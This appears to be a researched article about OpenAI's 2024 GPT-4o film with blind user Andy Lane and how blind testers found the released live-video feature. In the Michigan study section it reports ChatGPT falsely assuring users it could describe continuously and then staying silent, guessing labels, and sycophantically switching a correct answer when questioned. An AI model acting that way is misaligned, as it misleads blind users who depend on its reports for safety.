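# The Be My Eyes film in OpenAI's GPT-4o launch of May 2024

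## The London film and how it was made

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched an AI model named GPT-4o and released short films of people talking to it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, counted 16. In one, the model sang a lullaby about potatoes, and in another it took a student through a triangle problem. Another film followed Andy Lane, a blind man, around London. Lane held up a phone, and the model described what the camera picked up and helped him hail a taxi.

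The film showed live video AI, which receives a continuous stream of camera images and talks with the user about them. The public could not use it that day. OpenAI began releasing a version in ChatGPT in December 2024, and blind people also expected one in Be My Eyes, an app many of them already used. The film therefore raises three separate questions: whether the footage was real, whether the released product does the same things, and when blind people could use it. Answering the first question starts with how Lane and OpenAI made the film.

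### From single photos to live video

Be My Eyes is a free app, launched in 2015, that connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers by video call. A user who needs to know whether a tin holds soup or beans can point the phone at it, and the volunteer reads out the label. The volunteer sees live video and can speak up at any moment, so the user doesn't have to keep asking.

In 2023 Be My Eyes added an AI feature, Be My AI, which ran on OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 model and worked on single photos. Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) lists the steps: open the tab, take a picture, get a detailed description, then ask further questions in a chat. Suggested uses included reading the buttons on a washing machine and finding something dropped on the floor. OpenAI reported that 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day by September 2023.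 Be My Eyes warned testers to expect some hallucinations (confident but false statements by the AI) and told them the feature should not replace a white cane or guide dog.

Photos suit things that stay still. Be My Eyes also suggested using the feature to read the number of a bus at a bus station, where a bus usually stands long enough for a photo. A passing taxi doesn't stay in place that long and, worse, a blind person has to know it is there before taking the picture. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) describes how live video lets users ask about a changing scene directly, with less of the work of taking a photo and waiting for the answer.

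GPT-4o was supposed to make that kind of conversation quick enough to be useful. Before it, spoken conversation with ChatGPT used a chain of three models. The first turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. OpenAI's launch page, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), gives an average delay of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The chain also lost tone of voice and background noise. For GPT-4o, OpenAI trained one network on text, images and sound together, and reported that it answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person does in conversation. The launch page has no matching figure for video.

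OpenAI released only part of what it showed that day. Users could put in text and images and get text back. OpenAI said the new voice mode would reach some paying ChatGPT users "in the coming weeks", and that a small group of trusted partners would get the audio and video functions for their own software over the same period.

### The scenes

In the first scene VentureBeat described, the model told Lane that the King was in residence because it had identified the Royal Standard, the flag that flies over a royal residence while the monarch is there. This takes some background knowledge as well as eyesight, and many sighted tourists would have missed it. A single photo of the flag would have been enough, without video.

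The model also described some ducks, which Lane said were on a lake in Hyde Park. VentureBeat quoted it as saying they were "gently gliding across the water" and "not in a hurry". Lane found the moment emotional because he could follow what was happening without a person telling him. The model was describing movement, but it might well have produced much the same sentence from a single picture of ducks on calm water, as at least one blind viewer suspected at the time.

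The taxi scene is the one a photo tool could not have handled. Lane asked the AI to tell him when a taxi was coming, and it did. As he got in, it remarked that his guide dog was leading the way.

OpenAI noted above the films that they all run "at 1x real time", so the replies were not sped up. The note does not rule out cuts. On AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple devices, one user linked to a "full length video" of Lane's walk and guessed that it contained only a little more than OpenAI's version.

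### Lane's account of the filming

Lane supplied most of the public detail about the filming. On launch day and the next two days, he answered questions in *OpenAI live stream discussion* (2024), a thread that Gokul started on AppleVis. His account is useful because he held the phone and wrote before anyone had much reason to argue about the film.

He used the ChatGPT app rather than Be My Eyes, as he told a member who asked. He said OpenAI had sent a representative with the new model on her phone to film a blind person using the AI, so that OpenAI could use the video for its launch. When another member asked him to record more videos, showing everyday tasks, he replied in Gokul's thread that he couldn't because he had only had "the magical phone for a day" and no longer had access to that version.

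Viewers noticed that the sound changed during the taxi scene, which might look like a sign of tampering. Lane explained that he wore a microphone on his shirt cuff and held the phone up, away from it, while he waited. The phone came closer to the microphone when he walked to the cab and got in.

Lane also described things that he thought the cameras had missed or that the press had not mentioned. He asked the AI to tell him when someone with a red umbrella went past, and it did. It directed him up, down, left and right until a tree was in the middle of the picture. It commented on his sunglasses, and at one point it talked to his guide dog in a cute voice and told the dog he was good for helping. Lane is the only source for these details, but they suggest that the taxi was not the only thing that worked that day.

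Several sources suggest that Lane was connected to Be My Eyes. OpenAI's launch page captioned the film "GPT‑4o with Andy, from BeMyEyes in London". Lane's posts show that he knew Be My Eyes planned a beta test before a wider release. On 15 May he wrote that nobody had yet discussed the design of the new feature, because OpenAI had not opened the model's video functions to outside developers, and that he might soon ask the forum for ideas. An ordinary user doesn't usually collect design suggestions on a company's behalf. Much later, in February 2026, Be My Eyes (2026) presented its desktop product for workplaces through a conversation between Lane and its chief executive, Mike Buckley. The notes for a radio interview about the same product, Audioboom's *Be My Eyes Launch A Tool*, introduce the guests as "Mike and Andy from Be My Eyes".

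None of this gives his job title, and the 2026 material doesn't establish his position in 2024. He may have been an employee, a contractor or an unpaid tester. It is safe to say that he worked with Be My Eyes in some capacity, so he had a stake in the technology being well received. His posts are enthusiastic, so the cautions in them probably deserve more weight.

### The taxi, step by step

Lane told the story of the taxi twice on 14 May, and the two versions agree. He asked the AI to help him hail a taxi and to say nothing until it saw one. After a while he worried that it had forgotten, so he asked whether it was still looking. It replied that it was, and that a car had gone past but no taxi had come yet. Later, without being asked again, it told him that a taxi was coming.

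That last step is an unprompted alert, in which the AI starts speaking by itself when something it was told to watch for appears. Turn-taking, in which the AI speaks only after the user has spoken, is more common. The two can look alike in a short clip, because both show a person and a machine chatting about a street. With turn-taking, the end of the user's question is the signal to look and answer. An alert has no such signal, so the system has to keep checking new pictures against an old instruction and decide each time whether to speak.

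The "still looking" exchange is an ordinary turn in which Lane asked and the AI answered. If the remark about the other car was accurate, the AI had been watching the street while it was silent. But a passing car is a very safe guess in London, and Lane could not see whether there had been one. The alert is better evidence that the AI was watching, since there was a real taxi and he got in. The remark about the guide dog went further than the alert, because Lane had not asked the AI to watch for the dog.

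Turn-taking is a design choice, and OpenAI has since relaxed it for speech. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*, reported that the company's GPT-Live-1 voice model, released in July 2026, can talk and listen at the same time. This makes conversation smoother, but a model that can listen while it talks does not necessarily watch a road and speak up when a cab appears.

### How many pictures does it take to catch a taxi?

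Some members of the forum doubted that the model was processing video at all, and one thought it was still working from pictures. Lane replied with an estimate that the AI was taking between 2 and 4 frames per second from the camera. He gave no source, and in a later post he said that he didn't know the exact mechanics, only that the phone was sending a constant stream of images. His figure sounds low, since ordinary video runs at 24 frames per second or more.

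To illustrate with made-up but reasonable numbers, suppose a taxi travels at 30 km/h, or about 8.3 metres a second, and the camera has a clear view of the last 60 metres of road. The taxi is then in view for about 7.2 seconds, which gives roughly 14 frames at 2 a second or 29 at 4 a second. It moves 2 to 4 metres between frames. It takes fewer than 29 frames to tell that a taxi is coming, so the frame rate was enough if Lane's estimate is anywhere near right.

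Recognising the taxi is harder. At 60 metres it takes up a small part of a phone picture, other traffic may hide it, and it's no use if it already has a passenger. If the AI can only be sure at 30 metres, 3.6 seconds are left for it to speak, for Lane to raise an arm and for the driver to notice. A delay of 5.4 seconds, the average for the old voice mode with GPT-4, would let the taxi travel 45 metres, so it would be 15 metres past him before he heard anything. With a delay of 320 milliseconds, it would have moved less than 3 metres. Those delays come from spoken exchanges and may not apply to video alerts, but they give an idea of the margin. Lane said the delay was very low "if you have the perfect network connection", so on a busy street with a weak signal, a correct alert could easily come too late.

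An AI's ability to speak without being asked matters just as much. With an AI that only responds when spoken to, Lane would have to keep asking whether a taxi was coming. If he asked every 15 seconds, he would miss the same taxi, visible for 7.2 seconds, about half the time, and sometimes it would be nearly past him when the AI reported it.

Lane ran into a similar problem in another scene he filmed, where he had the AI describe what was passing a window. He thought it did this really well, but he had to keep asking what was out there now, or it went on describing the view from the last time he asked. This seems slightly inconsistent with his account of the ducks, in which the AI "just sat there describing what they were doing". The scenery may explain the difference. Slow ducks look much the same ten seconds later, so an old description still fits them, while the view from a window can change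 completely. To get round the problem, he suggested asking for an alert when a landmark came up, the same trick as with the taxi.

Lane was also open about hallucinations, mentioning them on launch day and again the next day, when he replied to a member who hated standing on the pavement while a ride-share driver sat waiting in the car. He suggested giving the AI the car's colour, model and the last three characters of its number plate, and letting it watch for the car. He thought this would work perfectly, but reminded everyone that language models sometimes make things up. The consequences of a mistake depend on the task. A blind person who tries to hail a taxi that the AI hallucinated will feel silly, but one who relies on a misread number plate may open the door of a stranger's car.

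## How the film was received and what it could prove

Lane's film competed for attention with OpenAI's other clips and a live stage presentation on the same day. VentureBeat described several of the film's scenes. Windows Central's *OpenAI's new GPT-4o went viral with a video demoing a 'seeing' AI* (2024) called the demos "impressive, bordering on mind-blowing", but was mostly about a different one, posted by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. In that clip, an AI without a camera asked another AI with one what it could see, and they finished by singing alternate lines of a song about it. The "blind" counterpart in the article's headline is the AI without a camera, not Lane.

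Media made for blind people paid more attention to London. Double Tap's podcast episode *Be My Eyes Updates & The Pace Of AI Development* included a clip of the AI describing the city's landmarks and an interview with Mike Buckley of Be My Eyes.

### What blind users wanted from it

On AppleVis, people started listing uses within hours. SeasonKing, the first to reply in Gokul's thread, wanted the AI to describe a film between lines of dialogue, find stains on a floor that was supposed to be clean, pick out a friend from her photo, and warn of a step or a dog lying on the footpath. Others wanted to find their ride-share car, hear what a bakery had on display, or check prices while shopping. One member looked forward to being able to tell whether the dog was sitting without touching it.

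Several of these would need unprompted alerts, since people walking down a street don't keep asking whether a step is coming. Lane tried to keep expectations in check. He was confident about the bakery but less so about television, which he hadn't had a chance to try.

Opinion split over the AI's emotional voice. Lane was most touched when the AI talked to his guide dog. Oliver, another member of Gokul's thread, thought the AI's enthusiasm for the dog was the best part of the film but also found it "kinda terrifying". Others on AppleVis expected the emotion to become tiring during dull everyday tasks, and one called the laughter "creepy". The same member pointed out that people who regularly use a screen reader, the software that reads out what is on a screen, stop noticing the voice and hear only the information, which would be hard to do with a voice that giggles.

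Paying subscribers who selected GPT-4o in the app after the launch got faster text but still had the old voice mode. When Prateek Dujari asked it to speak with emotion, it replied that it could only do so through its choice of words. Gokul asked whether it could look through the phone's camera, and it said it couldn't. The name probably caused much of the confusion, since it covered both the model in the films and the partial release. It also makes later accounts easy to misread. Be My Eyes users did not get live video in May 2024, though the American Foundation for the Blind's statement that Be My AI adopted GPT-4o that month could suggest that they did.

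By 22 May some of the excitement had worn off. Karok, who had asked on the first day to help with testing, wrote in Gokul's thread that it was a "bit of a let-down" to present the feature as ready to test and then make people wait, perhaps for nine months or more. Brian, who had called the taxi film "genius" the week before, described most of what people read about AI as "glorified media hype" and told the others to stop demanding a release date.

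### Was it only taking snapshots?

Doubts about the technology began on launch day, despite the enthusiasm. SeasonKing suspected that the AI in OpenAI's stage presentation took snapshots only when the presenter prompted it to look. Any video is a series of snapshots, so the important question is whether the AI keeps receiving them when nobody is speaking.

The clip with the two AIs is a partial test of the snapshot theory. As Windows Central described it, a second person came into view behind the user, made bunny ears and quickly left. The AI with the camera didn't mention her until the user later asked whether anything unusual had happened. A single picture taken at the moment of that question would have missed her. However, that AI had been answering the other AI's questions all along, and one of those could have triggered a picture while she was in view. Lane's taxi is better evidence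 against the theory because, by his account, no new question came just before the alert.

Gokul had a different reason to be careful: Google had shown something similar with its Gemini model, and it had turned out to be "a non-starter". In December 2023 Google had released a film in which Gemini seemed to chat aloud about drawings and hand gestures as a person made them. Google stated in the text under the film that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. It then told Bloomberg that its staff had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts, so the spoken conversation in the film had never taken place. In one scene Gemini appeared to recognise rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone, but according to Google's write-up for developers, the model had received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that it was a game.

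The comparison was reasonable in May 2024, but the London film is much more credible. OpenAI said its clips ran at normal speed, and Lane said he had held the phone and talked to the AI himself. If both statements are true, OpenAI did none of the things that made Google's film misleading.

Lane also answered the doubts about the stage presentation, writing in Gokul's thread that the model took a live stream from the camera and microphone and that nothing OpenAI had shown on stage was "in any way unrepresentative of its capabilities". He could vouch from experience that the AI answered him aloud, at conversational speed, about things around him. He could also check some of what it told him without sight, since he knew where his dog was and he got into the taxi.

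His testimony is weaker evidence for the rest. He couldn't check by eye what the ducks were doing, and one day with the model was too little to judge how representative any demonstration was. This doesn't make him unreliable, but saying that the model did something for him is a much smaller claim than saying that it does so in general.

### The live demonstration in Orlando

Stronger evidence came on 8 July 2024, at the annual convention of the National Federation of the Blind, a membership organisation of blind Americans. Bryan Bashin, vice-chair of Be My Eyes, gave a live demonstration of the feature on stage, which he called "the most dangerous thing possible". The federation's *General Session V Transcript* records the whole exchange. Danielsen (2024), in *Convention Roundup #NFB24*, reported a "rapturous reception" and pointed readers to a recording on the convention's archive page.

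Bashin began with requests that didn't need a camera. He asked about the Federation's logo and an asteroid called Ryugu, and had the AI repeat the asteroid's description in Spanish. He then switched to live video and asked what the AI could see. It described a conference room full of seated people, a podium and a banner with logos, including Google's. When he asked whether the audience was enjoying his talk, it said they seemed "engaged and attentive".

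An associate pointed the camera at the Federation's president, Mark Riccobono. Bashin supplied Riccobono's name, so the AI didn't have to recognise his face. It described a dark suit, a green shirt and short light-coloured hair, and said that Riccobono seemed focused on his presentation, although Bashin was the one presenting. Bashin also told the AI that Riccobono's hair was receding and then asked whether it really was. The AI agreed, and the audience laughed, but such a leading question tests very little.

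The most useful part came next, when Bashin asked Riccobono to do something for the camera without saying what. The AI said he was waving, then that he was waving again. Asked once more, it said he had his hand up high, and added that he was still keeping it up. The AI was following an action as it happened, which would be difficult with one picture per question. Riccobono, who is blind, could check the answers because he knew what his hand was doing, and sighted people in the room could check them too.

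A live showing is better evidence than an edited film because nobody can remove the failures. If the AI had frozen or misdescribed Riccobono, the audience would have heard it. Bashin said the phone was an iPhone 13 on an ordinary mobile network, so the feature didn't need special equipment. Still, he chose the questions, he may have rehearsed them, and a well-lit stage is easier than a wet street at night. The AI also gave descriptions only in response to questions. It gave no unprompted alert, so the evidence for that feature, the most impressive in the taxi scene, was still the film and Lane's account.

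Bashin had a stake in the product, but he spent much of the rest of the talk criticising AI models in general. He had to ask one model three questions before it told him who had sent a letter. Another described him as carrying a red-tipped cane, which he has never used. In the edited version in the Braille Monitor, the Federation's magazine, he also complains about an AI that announces "your Uber is here". "But where is here?" he asked. The same question applies to the London scene, in which the AI told Lane that a taxi was coming, but he still had to get to it, and his guide dog led the way.

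He also told the audience that they would have the feature "in a matter of weeks". That forecast was badly wrong, and by November Buckley had publicly expressed regret about the film. The stage demonstration was the best evidence that the technology worked, but a working prototype shows very little about how much testing is left.

### What one taxi can prove

If the footage is genuine, the AI spotted a taxi for a blind man at least once, but that doesn't mean it usually would. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it spots three taxis out of ten. A crew that films five separate attempts then has an 83% chance of getting at least one success, which is all a short film needs. If it spots nine out of ten, the crew will probably get the scene on the first try. Viewers would see the same film in both cases, even though only the more reliable product would be useful.

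Lane's story about the red umbrella adds a little evidence of reliability, since it brings the number of successful alerts to two. But a system that works half the time would get two out of two a quarter of the time. The scene provides even less evidence about false alarms, because testing for those would require a long stretch of street with no taxis, which a launch film is unlikely to include.

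It is also unknown how reliable the connection would be, although Be My Eyes has relevant experience from its calls to human volunteers. In the National Federation of the Blind's podcast episode *The Be My Eyes Ray-Ban Meta Smart Glasses partnership*, from November 2024, Buckley said that 7 to 10% of these calls fail and that connection problems cause probably three quarters of the failures, which works out at roughly 5 to 7.5% of all calls. Live video AI also has to send pictures from a phone over the internet, so it will presumably have similar trouble. The host, Jonathan Mosen, had called the film "frankly stunning" but asked what a user should do when the connection becomes patchy.

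OpenAI disclosed part of what a viewer would need to know. It stated the playback speed, mentioned Be My Eyes in the caption, and gave a rough timetable for the new voice mode and for its partners' access to video. The launch page doesn't include a failure rate for live video, the number of attempts the crew made, what they cut, or the quality of the phone's connection. Lane wrote about hallucinations and network problems on AppleVis, but most viewers of the film wouldn't have seen the posts.

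There is still a decent case for making films like this. Benchmarks usually score answers to questions already asked, so a model could do very well on them without ever alerting a user that a taxi has appeared. The film made the value of such alerts obvious in a few seconds. It also prompted blind people to describe their needs in detail, for free. SeasonKing's list would make a good set of tests for any live video AI. A member who appeared to work on Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for blind users, said in the AppleVis thread that the team was looking at how to bring the technology to the community.

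The film also put a blind person's needs into the launch of a mainstream product. This matters because, as Bashin told the convention, developers often don't consider that a user might be blind, or might hold a letter upside down. Pressure from blind users can change that. Bashin said OpenAI had wanted to blur faces in Be My AI but gave way after testers asked for descriptions of them. But the film didn't guarantee that OpenAI would attend to blind users' needs elsewhere. A week after the launch, a member called blindpk pointed out in Gokul's thread that ChatGPT's website, a year and a half after it opened, still had unlabelled buttons, which a screen reader can't identify properly. Blindpk had reported the problem several times.

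## The live video that ChatGPT released, tested by blind users

On 12 December 2024, seven months after the London film, OpenAI began releasing live video in ChatGPT under the name Advanced Voice with Video. Blind people with an eligible subscription in a supported country could then test for themselves whether the AI would look out for a taxi when asked, instead of relying on Lane's account or a stage demonstration.

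### From the film to the app

In May, OpenAI had been vague about when the camera would arrive. It wrote on the launch page that it would spend "the upcoming weeks and months" on the infrastructure, usability and safety work needed to release the remaining functions. Seven months fits that wording, but someone who had just watched the film could easily have expected the camera by summer.

Subscribers first got Advanced Voice Mode without the camera, in September, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT gets screensharing and real-time video analysis, rivaling Gemini 2*. Some alpha testers had the camera before the general release, and Neowin's *ChatGPT's Live Video (Vision) feature getting ready for a wider beta rollout* reported that they thought it worked flawlessly. Neowin also quoted text from a test version of the app, including a warning not to use the camera "for live navigation or decisions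 that may impact your health or safety".

The warning against using the camera for navigation is sensible, but it rules out much of what blind people had asked for in May, such as hearing about a step or a dog lying on the footpath. Hailing a taxi may not count as navigation, but walking up to one beside a busy road probably does. OpenAI kept the warning in the released app. Chang and colleagues noticed that it appeared only briefly when the camera started and that screen readers didn't read it out, so blind users, who had the most reason to navigate with the camera, were the least likely to learn that they shouldn't.

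Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus ($20 a month) and Pro ($200 a month) got the feature first. Enterprise and education customers had to wait until January, The Star's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT will respond to video feeds in real time* (2024) reported. OpenAI didn't tell free users whether they would ever get it, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT adds eyes to its voice with new screen and video sharing*. OpenAI also withheld the feature from the EU, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, according to VentureBeat. The UK wasn't on that list, so subscribers in London could use it.

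The live video also had a daily limit, which OpenAI hadn't published. *Advanced Voice Mode Video Capabilities in ChatGPT* (2024), a blog post, describes a reminder that appears when about 15 minutes remain for the day. Running out matters more to a blind person, who might be halfway through an errand, than to a sighted person asking about a landmark.

Early sighted users were impressed. Simon Willison, a software developer, got access the day after the release and introduced the AI to his chickens by name. Later in the conversation, it could tell them apart. OpenAI had promoted the unfinished version with a launch film, but Willison (2024) complained that its only page about the release was a list of frequently asked questions.

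### The Michigan study

Chang and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the released product more systematically. They recruited eight people, aged from 18 to their early seventies. Six were blind and two had low vision. All but one had used other apps that describe images or connect users with sighted helpers. Each session lasted two hours, and each participant received $50 and travel costs.

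Four of the nine tasks were about objects. Participants had to describe a souvenir cup, compare two spice bottles, sort four spray bottles by brand and scent, and pick out the chocolate with the most cocoa and the apple juice with the fewest calories. The other five were about places. Participants looked for an umbrella in a room, for the stairs or a lift, and for a sheltered bench outdoors. They also used the AI to learn what a building's atrium looked like and to work out how to describe their surroundings to a ride-share driver.

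Two researchers accompanied each participant and stepped in when safety required it. Participants could ask them for help or abandon a task. Chang and colleagues were more interested in how people used the AI than in whether they finished the tasks, so they reported dialogues and comments instead of success rates.

The AI did best when the object was in view and stayed still. An 18-year-old with low vision held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa. The AI correctly chose the one on the left, which had 70%, and gave the percentages for the other two. A man blind since birth asked it to read the label on a bar, and it asked him to angle the bar to reduce the glare. When he said he wasn't sure how, it told him to tilt the bar away from the light, confirmed that this was better, and read the label. With a photo app, he would have had to take a new picture after every adjustment.

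The AI's general knowledge sometimes helped as well. When a woman in her seventies turned the souvenir cup round and asked what the baseball on it represented, the AI named the city's Major League team. Chang and colleagues also count its advice about finding the umbrella as helpful. It suggested that she check near the door, under the table, or in a bag or drawer. She liked these suggestions, but calling them helpful seems generous, since the umbrella was on the table in front of her and a friend on the phone could have given the same advice without seeing the room.

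Partial information was often enough for people who already had good ways of getting around. A woman with some vision in one eye was looking for a building's entrance and couldn't make out the glass doors the AI had mentioned. When she asked for another landmark, it told her to head for the bright area. She followed the light, listened for people coming in, and found the door. She also praised the conversation for having "no delay or glitches" compared with remote human helpers, so the released product does seem to have the speed that OpenAI advertised in May.

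### Asking it to speak up

All eight participants tried to get the AI to keep describing what it saw without a new question each time, but none succeeded. Several made nearly the same request as Lane. One man said he was going to rotate a spice bottle and asked the AI to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, but he turned the bottle all the way round and heard nothing. Another participant asked it to say when it saw the umbrella, and a third wanted to hear about obstacles, signs and lift doors as she walked.

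The AI made this worse when six of the eight asked it directly whether it could give live descriptions and it assured them that it could. The man who had tilted the chocolate bar told it that he didn't think it was taking pictures continuously. It replied that it could see the camera feed in real time and that he didn't need to ask specific questions. He told it to describe what it saw as he moved the camera. It mentioned some acoustic panels, a large screen and a table with a coffee cup, then stayed silent while he panned around the room, and he said it was lying to him.

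Unless alerts work, a blind person standing at the kerb can't take silence as a sign that no taxi has come yet. Because the AI can give false assurances like this one, asking it won't settle whether they work. Lane got a similar assurance in London, but in that case an alert followed.

Participants worked around the problem by repeatedly asking short questions. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before the AI found it. This was tedious, but it worked because the umbrella wasn't moving. It would work much less well for a taxi that is in view for a few seconds.

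The fault doesn't seem to be inherent in the technology. Chang and Guo, two of the Michigan researchers, had already worked on WorldScribe, a 2024 research system that describes surroundings live as a blind person explores them. They acknowledge that it doesn't always adapt to what the user currently wants to know. Choosing what to mention is the difficult part, since a street contains thousands of things and most don't matter to someone who wants a taxi.

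### Wrong directions and cheerful mistakes

All eight participants said the AI gave bad directions. It told one woman that there was a staircase behind her when there wasn't. It told a 24-year-old woman that the lift should be behind a wooden door, and when she asked how it knew, it said it had assumed so from typical building layouts. Outdoors, it lost track of which way people were facing and told them to turn around when they had already done so.

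When ChatGPT couldn't see the answer, it often gave a plausible one instead of asking for a better view. One participant asked how many calories were in the juice, and it replied that juice typically has about 150 to 170 per serving and told her to check the label. None of the three cartons in the task was above 100. The woman who had liked its advice about the umbrella asked for the ingredients on two spice bottles whose ingredient lists faced away from the camera. It told her what such spices usually contain. When she asked it to check the label, it repeated much the same list, then asked whether she could read the label herself.

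The AI repeatedly made this kind of mistake. It asked people who couldn't see whether they noticed any signs, doors or closets, and it suggested that one woman ask someone nearby. Human volunteers on Be My Eyes know from the start of a call that the caller can't see. Several participants told the AI they were blind, but it made little difference. "I told it I can't see," one said. "It doesn't seem to comprehend."

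In a more worrying exchange, the 24-year-old held two spray bottles, and the AI correctly identified both as ruby grapefruit. She asked if it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus. It said that if the label said so, they definitely were, although its task was to read the label for her. When she asked what the label said, it reported peppermint citrus. She asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, and it apologised for misspeaking and thanked her for catching the error.

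This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. It is especially harmful here because asking "are you sure?" is one of the few checks available to someone who can't look. It also makes Bashin's leading question about Riccobono's hair in Orlando an even weaker test. Blind users can reduce the problem by asking open questions, such as what the label says, before offering a guess. But that would not have prevented the calorie error, because the question was already open.

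The friendly voice that many viewers had liked in the film also caused problems. The AI told participants "You're almost there!" after sending them the wrong way. One woman worried that it would encourage someone to keep going straight just as they were about to step off an edge. The man who had accused it of lying said it sounded so human that it gave "a false sense of security", and that he would prefer no information to misleading information. Most participants used the AI to supplement their existing skills, checking what it said with their canes, hands and hearing.

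### How far this contradicts the film

The released product could do a fair amount of what Lane's film showed. It could probably have identified a flag, and it could have described ducks if he had asked about them. But it could not reliably keep describing the ducks as they moved, and in Michigan it never gave the kind of alert that got Lane his taxi. By Lane's account, the AI in London also told him when someone walked past with a red umbrella, whereas the one in Michigan did not alert its user to an umbrella lying on a table.

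Eight people are too few to estimate how often the AI misreads a label, but they are enough to cast serious doubt on its alerts. If alerts had worked three times in ten and each participant had asked for one only once, the chance of all eight failing would have been about 6%, and several participants asked more than once. This calculation assumes the attempts were independent, which isn't quite true because everyone used the same product in the same places. Still, it seems likely that the released version couldn't give these alerts or gave them very rarely.

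The London footage could still be genuine. Lane used an early version on an OpenAI representative's phone, and OpenAI could have changed a lot in seven months. It may have reduced how often the AI processed images from the camera to save computing power, or stopped it from speaking first because people disliked the interruptions. Lane may also have been lucky. Chang and colleagues had only the version that subscribers got, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

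None of the nine tasks involved hailing a taxi or watching traffic. The ride-share task was the closest, but it tested whether participants could describe where they were, not whether the AI would notice a car arriving. In that task, the AI suggested that one participant tell his driver about "any pillars or columns around you", which he could not see. It also claimed to hear the surroundings, but retracted the claim when he questioned it.

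The participants had only a brief introduction to the feature, and regular users might learn to get more out of it. Google, which has a competing product, partly funded the study with an unrestricted gift. That is a reason for other researchers to run a similar study, but the main finding rests on recorded conversations in which the AI failed to speak after saying it would.

### What has changed since

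OpenAI has since replaced turn-taking in its main voice product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (8 July 2026) explained that Advanced Voice Mode used silence to detect the end of the user's turn. This probably explains what happened with the spice bottle. After the man made his request and the AI answered, nothing he did with the bottle counted as a new turn.

GPT-Live can listen while it talks, and it decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It will also stay quiet and listen if asked. These abilities are much closer to what a taxi alert requires, but GPT-Live launched without video. OpenAI wrote that it was working to add video and screen sharing "soon".

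The next version, GPT-Live-1.1, came out on 15 October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mention new voices and more natural accents but no camera, and its *GPT Live FAQ*, which covers that version, still lists video as unsupported. Subscribers who want the camera have to switch back to Advanced, the older voice mode, in the iPhone or Android app. ChatGPT users therefore couldn't combine the camera with GPT-Live's ability to decide when to speak. OpenAI may well have improved Advanced since the Michigan sessions, so the 2025 results don't reliably show how well it reads labels or gives directions now.

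Google kept the camera and adapted it for blind users, with mixed early results. In May 2025 SeasonKing, whose wish list had opened the AppleVis discussion a year before, tried the camera in Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant. SeasonKing (2025), *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close*, reports that the AI missed an earbuds case when the phone panned quickly around the room, and found it only when the phone was close and pointing straight at it. Another user in the thread asked the AI to describe a room. It gave less detail at first than Be My Eyes did, and the user had to keep asking questions to get the rest, much as the participants in Michigan did.

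Google also worked with Aira, a company whose trained staff describe surroundings to blind people over video calls. The two companies put Project Astra, a Google research prototype, into Aira's app, and human interpreters supervised the test sessions for safety, according to Aira's *Introducing Project Astra*. Such supervisors would have caught many of the errors in Michigan before anyone acted on them. Even so, the pilot excluded outdoor navigation for safety and technical reasons, the Braille Monitor (2025) reported in July.

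On 1 October 2026 Google launched Guided Vision, a mode of Gemini Live for blind and low-vision people on Android phones. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, reported that the mode gives spoken instructions such as "pan right", "tilt down" or "step back" when needed to improve the camera's view. Suggested uses include reading tiny labels, finding a dropped earbud and describing an unfamiliar room. More than 1,000 of Aira's testers helped develop the mode. Users can turn it on through TalkBack, Android's screen reader.

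Guided Vision addresses some of the Michigan complaints. An AI that takes its user's blindness into account should be less likely to ask them to read the label, and asking for a different angle should reduce its need to guess the ingredients. It's less clear whether it could help a user hail a taxi. Keverenge wrote that users can hear "real-time descriptions" of their surroundings and ask follow-up questions, which could mean a running commentary or just quick answers. The tasks Google suggests mostly involve stationary objects.

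The safety advice has hardly changed since ChatGPT's warning in 2024. Google tells people not to use Guided Vision to navigate, detect obstacles or replace a cane, according to InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Verge's coverage. A blind person could follow that advice and still use the AI to learn that a taxi was coming, if the AI announced it in time.

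## The wait for live video in Be My Eyes

ChatGPT's paying subscribers got a live camera seven months after the London film, but many blind viewers had been waiting for it in Be My Eyes, a free, familiar app built for people who can't see the screen. OpenAI's caption had linked Lane to the app. Its chief executive, Mike Buckley, was already looking forward to live video before the film came out. Six months afterwards, he said he wouldn't have released the film if he had known how long the wait would be.

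### Before the film

Around April 2024, the hosts of the Accessibility and Gen AI Podcast asked Mike Buckley, in the episode *Mike Buckley*, where the product was going. He replied, "Wearables and live interpretation of video." He said live video depended on model capability, GPUs (the chips that run the models) and battery power. He imagined people using it at a baseball game or during a movie, and thought it was coming "faster than we all realize".

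His experience with the photo feature gave him some reason for optimism. He told the hosts that he cold-called OpenAI in January 2023, that the two companies reached an agreement in February, and that Be My Eyes had a working prototype four weeks later. By the time of the wide release, 19,000 blind and low-vision people had tested it, and Be My Eyes had passed their reports of errors to OpenAI. If live video had followed the same timeline, testers would have had it within a couple of months of the film and everyone else within about a year.

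### How soon was "soon"?

On launch day, Lane wrote in Gokul's AppleVis thread that the new model would come to Be My Eyes "soon". About an hour later he added that he didn't know exactly when. He then said that Be My Eyes planned to run a beta test first. But OpenAI hadn't yet opened the model's video functions to outside developers, so the company had little to give its testers.

Buckley may have been more specific. In April 2025 an AppleVis user called SSWFTW recalled him saying in an interview, which the user didn't name, that the feature would come out "within 8 to 12 weeks something like that". Buckley discussed GPT-4o in a Double Tap episode released on 28 May 2024. Double Tap's *The Future Of AI And Accessibility With Be My Eyes* (2024), dated three days later, also covered real-time video. Neither set of programme notes includes a release date.

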